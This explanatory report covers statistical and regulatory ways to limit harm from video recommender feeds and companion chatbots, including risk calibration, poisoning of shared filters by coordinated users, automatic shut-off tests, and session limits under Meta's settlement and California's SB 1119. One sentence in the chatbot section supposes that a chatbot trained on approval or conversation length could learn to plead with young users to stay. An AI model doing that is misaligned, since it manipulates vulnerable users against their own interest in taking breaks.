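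One improvement is to set a user's loss to 1 if they flag more than two of 20 videos, and to 0 otherwise. A 2% limit then applies to the expected share of users with a bad list. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the same calibration rule works for this loss. They left open whether a similar guarantee is possible for CVaR.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration users, so a platform that calibrates only once may get a threshold that exceeds the harm limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran 1,000 calibrations of an image model that finds gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue it missed. The model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across runs. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the runs exceeded the limit, although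 some of the variation came from the test images. A platform that needs confidence in one particular threshold should use a stricter limit or a method that controls the chance of exceeding the limit.

### When people change after calibration

Calibration assumes that future users react as the calibration users did. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) bounds how much the expected loss can rise when they don't. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of users start to react in a new way, the expected loss can rise by up to one percentage point. A system calibrated to a 2% limit could then have an expected loss of up to 3%. If all the new harm fell on that 1% of users, every item recommended to them could be unwanted.

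The paper's remedy is to give some calibration data more weight, such as data from recent users. This helps with gradual change, but it can't account for a reaction that no user has had yet.

The filter can also cause the change. A user who keeps seeing old videos may start flagging them out of boredom, which makes the next threshold stricter and brings in more old videos. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deal with such feedback by starting from the safest setting and loosening it in steps. After each step, they collect new data and allow a looser threshold only if

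observed loss + margin for sampling error + s × size of the step ≤ ε

The number s must be larger than the rate at which changing the threshold can change people's behaviour. Suppose the estimated loss at a looser threshold is 1.0%, the sampling margin is 0.4 percentage points, and s is 5 percentage points per unit. Loosening the threshold by 0.10 gives 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.9%, which is within a 2% limit. Loosening it by 0.20 would give at least 2.4%, which exceeds the limit.

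If s is large enough, every step stays within the limit with high probability. But nobody knows the true rate for a feed, and Li and colleagues tested the method on credit decisions. The order of the steps is useful even without the exact guarantee, because the first users face the strictest filter.

### How 40 users can spoil a shared filter

A shared threshold also lets a few people affect everyone's feed. In the example with 999 calibration users, the losses could total at most 19. If ten of those users flag everything they see, they use up 10 of the 19, and the losses of the other 989 must average at most 0.9%, so the platform has to filter much more strictly for everyone. With 20 such users, no threshold satisfies the rule.

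*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni et al., 2026) tested such attacks on the Kuaishou filter. Flagging only the videos with the lowest risk scores is more effective than flagging everything, because these videos stay in the feed until the threshold is very strict. A group of 40 coordinated users, about 1% of those in the calibration data, cut nDCG for other users by up to 20% while flagging at most 1% of the videos they saw.

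The formal guarantee still holds under the attack, and other users see fewer unwanted videos than the platform promised. But the rest of their feed gets worse because the filter replaces new videos with old ones. In the strongest attacks, up to 80% of recommendations were repeats.

The worst case assumes that attackers know the platform's hidden risk scores, but outsiders could use the number of likes as a rough guide. When about eight users each flagged a tenth of what they saw, the informed attack cut nDCG by about 10%, while the attack based on likes cut it by about 2%. Attackers also failed to suppress a chosen topic. Flagging every video with a particular tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than flagging the same number of videos at random, because the threshold depends only on how many videos people flag.

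Sincere users can have the same effect. In the 2025 study, people who flagged many videos made the shared threshold stricter than others needed.

De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating each user's threshold from that user's own history. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4 compared with the shared threshold, and nearly eliminated repeats. However, with a 2% limit, the rule must use the strictest setting for any user with fewer than 49 calibration results, even if she has never flagged a video.

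After that, if she still flags nothing, her measured loss is zero and the rule instead gives her the loosest filter available. Under a shared threshold, other people's flags gave her some protection. Personal thresholds therefore stop the 40 attackers but give the least protection to viewers who watch distressing videos without flagging them. A platform that adopts personal thresholds should keep a shared minimum level of filtering, based on evidence of harm that doesn't depend on users pressing a button.

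## Testing a policy before release and shutting it off automatically

A platform can estimate a new policy's effects without putting anyone at risk by using old logs of how people reacted when the old policy made the same choice. These logs contain little evidence about rare outcomes, so the platform can also count severe cases after release and return everyone to the default policy if there are too many. The count can detect rare harms, but only after the policy has harmed some people.

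### Reweighting old logs

Suppose the old policy chose at random between two videos, showing X to 10% of users and Y to 90%, and the new policy would show each to half of them. The log has 1,000 entries:

| | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 100 | 900 |
| Outcomes of −10 | 5 | 9 |
| Outcomes of +1 | 95 | 891 |
| Weight | 0.50/0.10 = 5 | 0.50/0.90 ≈ 0.56 |

In the raw log, 14 of 1,000 outcomes (1.4%) are bad, 5 from X and 9 from Y. The new policy would show X five times as often, so each X result counts five times, and each Y result counts 0.56 times. This weighting raises the estimated share of bad outcomes to (5 × 5 + 9 × 0.56)/1,000, or 3%, and lowers CVaR at τ = 5% from −2.1 to −5.6.

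Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, do this for every outcome level t, which gives an estimate of the whole distribution:

F(t) = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(rᵢ ≤ t), where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / β(aᵢ|xᵢ)

F(t) is the estimated share of outcomes at or below t, and rᵢ is the outcome of log entry i. The weight wᵢ is the new policy's probability of showing that user that item, divided by the old policy's probability. The analyst can calculate the mean, variance and CVaR from the curve F. One error margin for the curve covers all of them, so checking CVaR at several tail levels doesn't weaken the guarantee.

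The method needs an old policy that made some choices at random. If that policy always showed each user the item with the highest predicted watch time, the log contains no evidence about how users would have responded to the other items.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. Huang and colleagues reduce the noise with a "doubly robust" estimator, which starts from a model's prediction of the distribution and uses the weighted log only to correct it. On one dataset, this estimator needed about a tenth as much data as plain reweighting for the same accuracy. On another, where the model was poor at first, it did worse than plain reweighting until it had more data. They tested CVaR at τ = 50%, which is far easier to estimate than CVaR at τ = 1%.

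### What a million log entries can't show

Suppose the log has a million entries and the old policy showed a certain item in 1% of them, or 10,000 times. If the item severely harms one viewer in 10,000, the log will contain one case on average, but there is a 37% chance that it contains none, in which case the estimated harm is zero.

If the new policy would show the item to everyone, each showing has a weight of 100, so one case more or less changes the estimated harm rate by 1 in 10,000, as much as the rate itself. The formal guarantee is much weaker. At 95% confidence, the tighter of the two bounds in Huang and colleagues gives a margin of about ±0.061 for the curve, some 600 times the harm rate. For CVaR, that margin is multiplied by the range of the scale and divided by τ. At τ = 5%, the result is 1.2 times the whole range, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible value of CVaR.

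Harm from repetition is even scarcer in logs. If the old policy put a sad video in a random 10% of slots, a million runs of five slots would include only about ten made up entirely of sad videos. Huang and colleagues' method also treats each choice separately, and they leave sequences of choices to future work.

When a platform compares many candidate policies and picks the one with the best estimate, it often picks one whose estimate is too high by luck. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, call this the optimiser's curse, and found in simulations that marking down uncertain estimates led to better recommendations. Their work concerns the mean, and Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, extend the idea to CVaR and other risk measures.

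Wan and colleagues' method can assume the worst possible outcome wherever a policy would show users something the old policy never showed similar users. Suppose a policy does this to 2% of users, everyone else gets +1, and the worst possible outcome is −20. Its estimated CVaR at τ = 5% is (0.02 × (−20) + 0.03 × 1)/0.05 = −7.4, even if those 2% would have been fine. The method therefore favours policies close to the old one, which seems right when there is no evidence about the alternative. Wan and colleagues prove that the error for CVaR shrinks as fast with more data as the error for the mean, but it is still proportional to 1/τ.

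Simulators can supply some of the missing cases. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a tester can start from any chosen step. A short pilot identifies the steps that contribute most to uncertainty about CVaR, and the remaining tests concentrate on those. On a standard navigation problem, this cut the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs using the same amount of simulation. A chatbot tester could likewise sample many replies to a message about self-harm, without waiting for the topic to come up in simulated conversations.

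The pilot can miss a rare outcome, in which case the method allocates too little to the step that causes it. Bourigault and colleagues guard against this by basing half of the allocation on how often each step occurs. The method does not show how a real person would react to the reply.

### A test that stays valid under constant checking

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst looks at the data once. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more looks. An automatic shut-off must check the data continually, so it needs a different kind of test.

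Suppose one user in 10,000 has a severe outcome each week under the default policy, and the designer wants to know if a new policy doubles that. After x cases in m blocks of 10,000 user-weeks, the likelihood ratio is

LR = 2ˣ · e⁻ᵐ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if harm has doubled than if it hasn't changed. It starts at 1, doubles with each case, and falls by 63% with each block of exposure.

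If the new policy is harmless, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value stays at 1. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. A rule that stops the policy at a ratio of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever stopping a harmless policy, even if a program checks the ratio every minute. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* proves the same property for a more general test of counts, with examples from software releases and payment pages.

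Suppose that 100,000 users get the new policy each week and that harm has doubled, so there are about 20 cases a week instead of 10. After one week and 20 cases, the ratio is about 48. After 1.2 weeks and 24 cases, it is 103, and the policy stops. Twelve of the 24 cases would not have happened under the default policy. The stopping time varies a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 weeks.

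A higher threshold means fewer false stops but more people harmed:

| Stop at a ratio of | Chance of ever stopping a harmless policy | Weeks to stop if harm doubles | Cases by then | Of which excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 5% | 0.8 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 | at most 1% | 1.2 | 24 | 12 |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | 1.8 | 36 | 18 |

If only 1,000 users get the policy, the test needs about 119 weeks and about the same 24 cases. A cautious release therefore spreads the harm over a longer time without reducing the number of people harmed before the test stops the policy. A small first stage is still worth having because it limits the damage from common harms. If the policy severely harms 1% of users a week, the ratio passes 100 at the seventh case, within the first week and with only 1,000 people exposed.

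The test is tuned to a doubling of harm, so if harm rises by less than about 44%, the ratio tends to fall instead of rising. A 40% increase would add four cases a week, or about 200 a year, and has about a one-in-three chance of never triggering the shut-off. A designer should fix this in advance, for example by calculating a second ratio tuned to a 20% increase and stopping the policy when the average of the two reaches 100. The average is also a fair game, so the 1% limit still holds. A 40% increase then takes about ten weeks to detect, and a doubling takes 1.4 weeks instead of 1.2. Lindon and Malek's test averages over all possible effect sizes, so it will eventually detect any difference.

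The ratio also keeps falling while the policy is harmless, so harm that begins later takes longer to detect. If users' reactions changed after ten harmless weeks and harm then doubled, the test would take about nine more weeks to stop the policy, and about 90 excess cases would have occurred by then. Starting a new test every week shortens this delay, but each new test has its own chance of a false stop. With 52 tests a year, a threshold of 5,200 for each keeps the total chance of a false stop at 1%, and a doubling takes about 2.2 weeks to detect.

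### Finding the normal rate

All these figures assume that the designer knows how common the outcome is under the default policy. If the true rate is 1.5 per 10,000 and the designer believes it is 1, the test will stop a harmless policy after about 12 weeks.

Vaccine monitoring has run into this problem. The US programme described in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* adopted weekly likelihood-ratio tests and tried them on vaccines with known risks. Based on trials, the team expected an older whooping-cough vaccine to cause more seizures than its replacement, but it seemed to cause fewer. The recorded seizure rate had been changing, most likely because data collection had improved.

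A control group that stays on the default policy during the same weeks solves most of this. Lindon and Malek's test uses only which group each new case comes from. If 900,000 users stay on the default and 100,000 get the new policy, about 10% of cases should come from the new policy if it is harmless, and 18% if it doubles harm. A rise in distress during exam season leaves these shares unchanged if it raises both groups' rates in the same proportion. With a threshold of 100, the test takes about 1.4 weeks and 14 excess cases to detect a doubling of harm, only slightly more than when the normal rate is known. With 100,000 users in each group, it would take 2.7 weeks and 27 excess cases, so it helps to keep most users on the default.

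User-weeks also aren't independent, since the same people come back. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, correct for this in tests at Meta by calculating how many independent days the data are worth:

effective days = t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days)

If the daily values for every pair of days in a week have a correlation of 0.5, the week provides only as much information as 49/28 = 1.75 independent days. Treating it as seven independent days would produce far too many false alarms. When the signal is a count of severe cases, the simplest remedy is to count each person only once.

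Reporting delays cause more harm than any of these refinements prevent. If outcomes reach the platform three weeks late, the policy runs three weeks longer and causes about 30 more excess cases. A platform may need a second, faster signal, such as how many users get long runs of similar sad videos, even though exposure is a less direct measure of harm. Standard sequential tests also assume that earlier data don't change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. Reviewers who reclassify old reports can therefore invalidate a test that has already used them.

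### When the harm falls on a minority

Stopping tests usually compare averages, so they can miss harm to a small group, just as objectives that maximise averages can. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial with 2,000 participants in which a treatment harmed 10% of people by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. A common stopping test, applied once at the halfway point, ended the trial less than 20% of the time.

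Averaged over everyone, the harm to 10% of users is only 0.1 standard deviations. With 500 people in each arm at the halfway point, the expected test score is about 1.6, and the test stops the trial only above 2.37. Testing the harmed 10% alone, about 100 people across both arms, would give a score of about 5. If the treatment also helped the majority, the overall average could show no harm.

The difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which group to test. Adam and colleagues propose a method called CLASH, which has two stages at each checkpoint:

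1. A machine-learning model estimates the treatment's effect on each participant from features such as age or device. It makes this estimate from other participants' data, so that one person's bad luck can't make that person look vulnerable. It also gives a standard error. The participant's weight is then the estimated probability that the treatment harms them by more than a small amount δ.
2. An ordinary stopping test runs on the weighted data, so people who are probably harmed count almost fully and the rest count for little.

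For example, let δ be 0.1. Someone with an estimated harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. Someone with an estimated benefit of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.02.

In simulations with 4,000 participants and a harmed group of 12.5%, CLASH stopped harmful trials much more often than the ordinary tests did, without stopping harmless trials more often. For large effects, it did as well as a test that was given the harmed group from the start.

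Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to a technology company's test of a software update on 500,000 people. The update made the product clearly worse in one of eight regions and better in two others. With a checkpoint every 20,000 people, CLASH would have stopped the experiment at 40,000 people, compared with 60,000 for the ordinary test and 80,000 for an earlier method that also searches for harmed groups. The researchers then shuffled the order of the data 1,000 times. In 63% of the shuffles, CLASH stopped at the same checkpoint as a test that was given the worst region in advance.

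These harmed groups were large, but the viewers harmed by sad videos in the earlier example were only 0.5% of users, which would be 20 people in a trial of 4,000. Adam and colleagues report that CLASH can struggle when it has only 10 to 20 results from the harmed group. CLASH also needs features that distinguish the group, so it can't find people with depression if they look like everyone else in the data. Its guarantee against false stops holds only for large samples. The later paper *GAAVI* (2026) cites CLASH and deals with estimates for people with different features, where the estimates stay valid under continuous checking.

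A platform that already has sensible groups, such as age bands or countries, can run the counting test on each. Suppose the new policy doubles severe harm in one group of 10,000 users and changes nothing for the other 90,000. The total rate rises by only 10%, so the overall test, which looks for a doubling, would probably never stop the policy. With ten groups and a threshold of 1,000 for each, the harmed group's test does stop it, though only after about 18 weeks and 18 excess cases, and the chance of any false stop is still at most 1%.

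### Stopping, falling back and restarting

Large companies already shut off experiments automatically. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes a system that releases each change in stages. During the first 24 hours, the system shuts the experiment down if an important metric falls by more than 20% and the adjusted p-value is 0.01 or less. Since this became the default, more than 85% of Airbnb's experiments have started this way, and the company credits the system with preventing dozens of incidents. One worry was that false alarms would force teams to restart experiments.

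Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a Bing test in which a bug sent people to an error page until an automatic shutdown ended the test. Microsoft requires stronger evidence for early results and recommends checking every metric by segment, such as country or browser. Spotify requires every experiment to monitor "guardrail" metrics that must not get worse. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) attributes all these rollbacks to guardrails but also counts features that merely failed to improve their target, so the share that made anything worse is unclear.

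These systems are good at catching broken software, but they would miss most of the harm that concerns us here. The sad videos in the earlier example raised average viewing time by 0.25%, so a rule triggered by a 20% fall would not detect them. Airbnb's 24-hour window would also close before a week of such videos had affected anyone's mood. These systems need a signal that measures severe harm. They should also ignore harmless changes in the data, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends for monitoring in general.

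Clinical trials have more experience with harm itself, and their stopping rules vary. King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees* reports that the FDA considers the threshold for stopping early to be usually lower for harm than for benefit. But under the plan in *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, the defibrillation trial would stop for harm only if a single analysis, after 450 patients, gave a one-sided p-value below 0.0005. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, complain that protocols often leave the rules vague or omit them.

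Trials also separate the people who watch the data from those who run the study. In the defibrillation trial, a statistician and two clinicians with no other connection to it review the results and recommend what to do, but the principal investigator makes the final decision. The committee in *When enough is enough*, an account of a trial in critically ill African children, could recommend ending the whole trial, stopping one treatment, or stopping recruitment in one subgroup. A platform that finds harm in one age band has the same options.

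The sources disagree about how much to automate. Adam and colleagues say that CLASH should inform people's decisions, not replace them, because stopping a test can deprive others of a benefit. Perini and colleagues found that experimenters often delay stopping a test after it has given its result, to collect more data or check other metrics, and that this undermines the test's guarantees. They want a program to enforce the stop and allow a delay only if a data check agreed in advance fails. Their tests are used to decide whether to launch or abandon features, and don't cover harm. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender that runs its own experiments, automating some of these decisions and leaving others to people. Severe deterioration blocks a change, moderate deterioration sends it to a person, and some metrics are only for observation.

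For severe harm, the program should stop the policy at once and people should decide whether to restart it. A mistaken stop costs some average reward for a few days, and the platform can reverse it. In the example, every week of hesitation adds ten excess cases, which nobody can undo. The complete rule might look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Signal | Each user's first confirmed severe outcome, counted separately for the new and default policies |
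| Threshold | A likelihood ratio of 100 overall, or 1,000 in any of ten groups fixed in advance |
| Checking | Continuous, with the program stopping the policy as soon as the ratio crosses the threshold |
| Fallback | The default policy, which most users have never left |
| Restart | A decision by reviewers who don't report to the product team, with written reasons |

Two thresholds give two chances of a false stop, so the total here is at most 2%.

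The fallback has to work when it's needed, and an old model that hasn't learned from recent data may no longer be good enough. Keeping a large control group on the fallback ensures that it stays available and shows how well it still works.

Restarting needs the strictest rule. If the product team can reset the ratio to 1 and try again, each attempt with a harmful policy causes about 12 more excess cases, and three restarts bring the total to about 48. Reviewers should allow a restart only if they find a specific error in the data or the team has changed the policy, and the new release should begin with a small group. Something other than the policy can also cause a fast signal. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* notes that rapid vaccine monitoring has limited ability to rule out other explanations and is best followed by a fuller study. A platform can do that study while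 users are on the default.

False stops add up across a large company. Microsoft runs tens of thousands of A/B tests a year, and at a threshold of 100, every 10,000 harmless tests could produce up to 100 false stops. That seems acceptable for preventing severe harm, but it wouldn't be if every trivial metric could also stop a release.

### Shutting off a policy for one user

A policy that is safe for nearly everyone may seriously harm one person, and no population test will stop it for that person. Trials have a separate rule for harm to individuals. In *Effectiveness and acceptability of two insertable device models for non-surgical management*, a trial of devices for women with obstetric fistula, physicians consider withdrawing a participant if a device harms her so much that she can't continue using it, while the rule for stopping the whole trial is statistical. The comparison is limited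 because a physician can examine the patient, while a platform usually has only a few ambiguous signals.

A likelihood ratio can combine those signals over time. Suppose software finds a sign of distress on 1% of days for a typical user and on 30% of days for someone in crisis. A day with a sign multiplies the ratio by 30, and a day without one multiplies it by 0.71. One sign raises the ratio to 30, which is weak evidence when the platform is running the same test on a million people. The platform can respond with small, reversible steps first and save the drastic ones for stronger evidence:

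| Ratio | Step | Average time to reach it in a crisis | False alarms per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stop adding similar videos and mix in other material | 4 days | up to 100,000 |
| 100 | Tell the user what has changed, and offer a helpline and a way to reset the feed | 8 days | up to 10,000 |
| 1,000 | Return the user to the default policy and stop learning from viewing time | 11 days | up to 1,000 |
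| 10,000 | Have a trained person offer help | 14 days | up to 100 |

These invented figures treat each day's sign as independent, which is optimistic because a film or a bad week at work can produce several signs in a row. They also apply to only one round of testing, and restarting the test each month would multiply the false alarms. Still, they show why one threshold isn't enough. If the platform did nothing until the ratio reached 10,000, someone in crisis would typically get the same feed for two weeks. If staff called everyone whose ratio reached 10, up to 100,000 people who were fine could get a call about their mental health, and staff would have no time for the people who needed help.

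Some signals require action without waiting for a ratio. If a user tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight, it should offer her human help in that conversation. The steps are for ambiguous patterns, where waiting for more evidence makes sense.

Whether a step is worth taking depends on what it does to the people who get it by mistake. If b is the benefit to someone in distress, c is the cost to someone who isn't, and p is the share of alarms that are right, the step does more good than harm when

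b / c > (1 − p) / p

If a detector is right 12% of the time, the benefit to a correctly flagged user (b) has to be more than about seven times the harm to a wrongly flagged one (c). Showing the user a few different videos probably meets this condition, but closing their account probably doesn't, since they may lose friends, messages and a support group.

Abrupt withdrawal can also harm people the detector flags correctly. In that case b is negative, and no detector is accurate enough to justify withdrawal. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because she has nobody else could lose her only company when she most needs it, with no explanation. She might also turn to a service with no safeguards, which is how harm happens in Chee and colleagues' model.

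The shut-off should therefore remove the harmful pattern and leave the rest of the service working. A feed can phase out the sad videos over a few days while keeping the user's contacts and saved material. A chatbot can stop validating a delusion but keep answering, and it can bring in a human before it ends a conversation. The user should be able to reverse the mild steps herself, because many of the alarms that trigger them will be wrong. After the last step, a trained person should decide with her when personalisation resumes. If it resumes automatically with her old viewing record, the system will predict that she wants the same videos and start showing them again.

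## Session limits and enforced breaks

A session limit caps how long someone can use a product in one sitting or in one day. Unlike a shut-off, it doesn't need a signal that something is wrong, so it also applies to people in trouble who never produce one.

A limit's effect depends largely on who can lift it. Users can swipe past a reminder to take a break. Other limits close the app until the user overrides them, which may require a wait or a parent's permission. A hard stop lasts until a fixed time, and neither the user nor a parent can lift it. News reports sometimes confuse these categories. AP's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (2026) calls Meta's new two-hour cap for teenagers a "hard limit", although a parent can remove it.

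### Limits that people set for themselves

The evidence that limits can work comes mainly from a 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reported in their paper *Digital Addiction* (2021). They tested two treatments against control groups among 1,933 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

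In the payment treatment, participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In the limit treatment, participants could set a daily limit for each app, and the phone closed the app when the time ran out. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Some participants could override a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't override it at all.

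| | Payment | Self-set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in daily use while in force | 56 minutes (39%) | 22 minutes (16%), over 12 weeks |
| Fall in the three weeks after payments ended | 19 minutes | – |
| Fall in the three weeks after that | 12 minutes | – |
| Change in overall well-being | +0.09 standard deviations | +0.04, not statistically significant |

People who had earned the payments still used these apps less after the money stopped. This suggests that use is partly habit, so using an app less today makes it easier to use it less later.

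The limits instead test whether people use these apps more than they intend to. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set limits tight enough to affect their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limit-setting tool. People have little reason to pay to restrict themselves unless they expect to break their own plans.

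Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They started from the 22 minutes that limits saved and assumed, conservatively, that limits remove self-control problems completely. Habit then makes the long-run effect larger, because each extra minute today increases use later. As a rough illustration, if every extra minute eventually led to another 0.54 minutes, the total would be

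22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 22 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48 minutes

The 22-minute effect was measured, while the 48-minute estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger estimates. The 31% is the share of their use time that people would cut if they could stick to their own plans, and much of that time may be merely wasted rather than harmful.

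### What the experiment shows about the heaviest users

*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), shows how participants vary around the average. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% accounts for at least 13 minutes of the 48-minute average, or 27% of all excess use.

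The average effect of the limits can't show whether they helped this group. If the 13% had ignored their limits entirely and everyone else had cut 25 minutes, the average saving would still have been about 22 minutes. However, Allcott and colleagues report that both treatments had more positive effects on people who scored higher on measures of addiction at the start. This suggests that self-set limits help people with larger problems, at least among those who volunteer for a study.

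The experiment provides very little evidence about severe harm, which is different from heavy use. Both treatments reduced habits such as losing sleep to the phone, and the payments improved concentration, but neither treatment significantly changed depression or anxiety. If a feed severely harmed 0.5% of users, as in the earlier example, the study would include about ten such people across all its groups, too few for the researchers to detect an effect on them.

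Voluntary limits also depend on users recognising that they have a problem. Participants in the control group underestimated their future app use by about 4%, even after being reminded of their past use. This average error is small, but someone who can't look away from distressing videos may make a much bigger one. The participants' average age was 34. Results for those under 30 were similar, but the study included no one under 18, the age group that most of the new rules cover.

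### TikTok's 60-minute default

TikTok sets a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers. After reaching it, they can keep watching by entering a passcode.

*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), an NPR report, describes internal documents about TikTok's 60-minute limit tool, which became public because Kentucky's attorney general had improperly redacted a lawsuit. In TikTok's tests, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes. The actual fall of about 1.5 minutes was about 3% of that.

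The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16%, compared with 1.4% for TikTok's. Friction probably explains part of the difference. TikTok's passcode takes seconds to enter, and users have to decide whether to enter it when the next video is most tempting. Most participants in the experiment had to wait, which gave the temptation time to fade. Allcott and colleagues regard the best length of delay as an open question, since people may abandon a limit that is too rigid.

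Consent also matters. The participants chose their own limits, and the surveys helped them match those limits to the amount of use they considered ideal, so the limits enforced decisions they had already made. TikTok set a 60-minute limit for everyone, including teenagers who did not want to watch less and had little reason to respect it.

TikTok also had a financial reason not to want a large effect. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit alleges that TikTok's first measure of success was public trust gained through media coverage, and that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. A tool as effective as the one in the experiment would have exceeded that threshold.

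TikTok says the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The comparison also has weaknesses, because one study tested adult volunteers and the other tested teenagers, and neither separates the effects of friction, consent and incentives. But even a company acting in good faith will tend to find reasons to keep a limit weak if it earns money from viewing time. Regulators should therefore ask for the measured fall in use, especially among the heaviest users, as well as proof that the tool exists.

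### Meta's two-hour limit

In August 2026, Meta settled a case in which US states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to ensnare young people. Meta denies liability. Meta (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day across the two apps for users under 18, who need a parent's permission to turn it off. The apps will also close to teenagers between midnight and 6 a.m.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that messages, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit. Accounts that Meta can link to the same teenager share one allowance, so opening a second account shouldn't provide another two hours. When a parent agrees to loosen the limit, Meta must ask whether the change should last for a day, a week, 30 days or until the parent reverses it. This is a sensible way to keep a single exception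 from becoming permanent.

Meta also has to show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use and impose pauses at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. These must become longer or more prominent as use increases. Meta must also give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform, with separate figures for teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. This reporting requirement could be more useful than the pauses, because the data will show whether they affect the teenagers who use the apps most.

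The deadline for the pauses is late December 2026. The settlement gives Meta six months from 27 August to make its main changes to the apps.

### California's limits on companion chatbots

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The law covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

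Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings for anyone under 18 must

- limit a single continuous session to one hour,
- limit total chatting to two hours a day,
- turn off push notifications, and
- turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings, so a child with no linked parent can't go past the two-hour limit. These duties begin on 1 July 2027. The previous California law required only a reminder every three hours to take a break.

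The text leaves two gaps. Its definitions don't specify how long a break must last before a new session can start, so a company could argue that closing the app for a minute is enough. The daily limit also applies to each company separately, so a child could use chatbots from three companies for two hours each, or six hours a day, without any company breaking the rule.

The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often, either of which could undermine a limit. Unlike a video feed, a chatbot can plead with a user to stay, and it might learn to do so if it is trained on approval or length of conversation.

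According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's duties were too prescriptive, and another business group objected that they would cost startups disproportionately. A company can avoid most of the duties by keeping children out, though it must still check ages.

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower that limit over the following weeks. The reduction was gradual, but less than four weeks is a short time for a teenager who has come to rely on a chatbot.

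### Rules against features that prolong use

Another approach is to remove the features that keep people watching. AB 1709, a companion law to SB 1119, bans "addictive" feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from January 2027. CalMatters reports that platforms must either stop offering these features to users under 16 or keep those users off the platform. Parents can't consent to an exception.

The law's future is uncertain because Meta, TikTok and Google have challenged it in federal court (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). The companies argue that the First Amendment protects their right to choose and distribute content. In August 2026, a judge had already refused to block an earlier California law on addictive feeds. He reasoned that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not the company's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge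 won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). EPIC, a privacy group that isn't neutral because it filed a brief in the earlier case, argues in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the new cases mostly repeat what that court rejected.

In preliminary findings in February 2026, the European Commission also objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised feed. It said that the app's time-management tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

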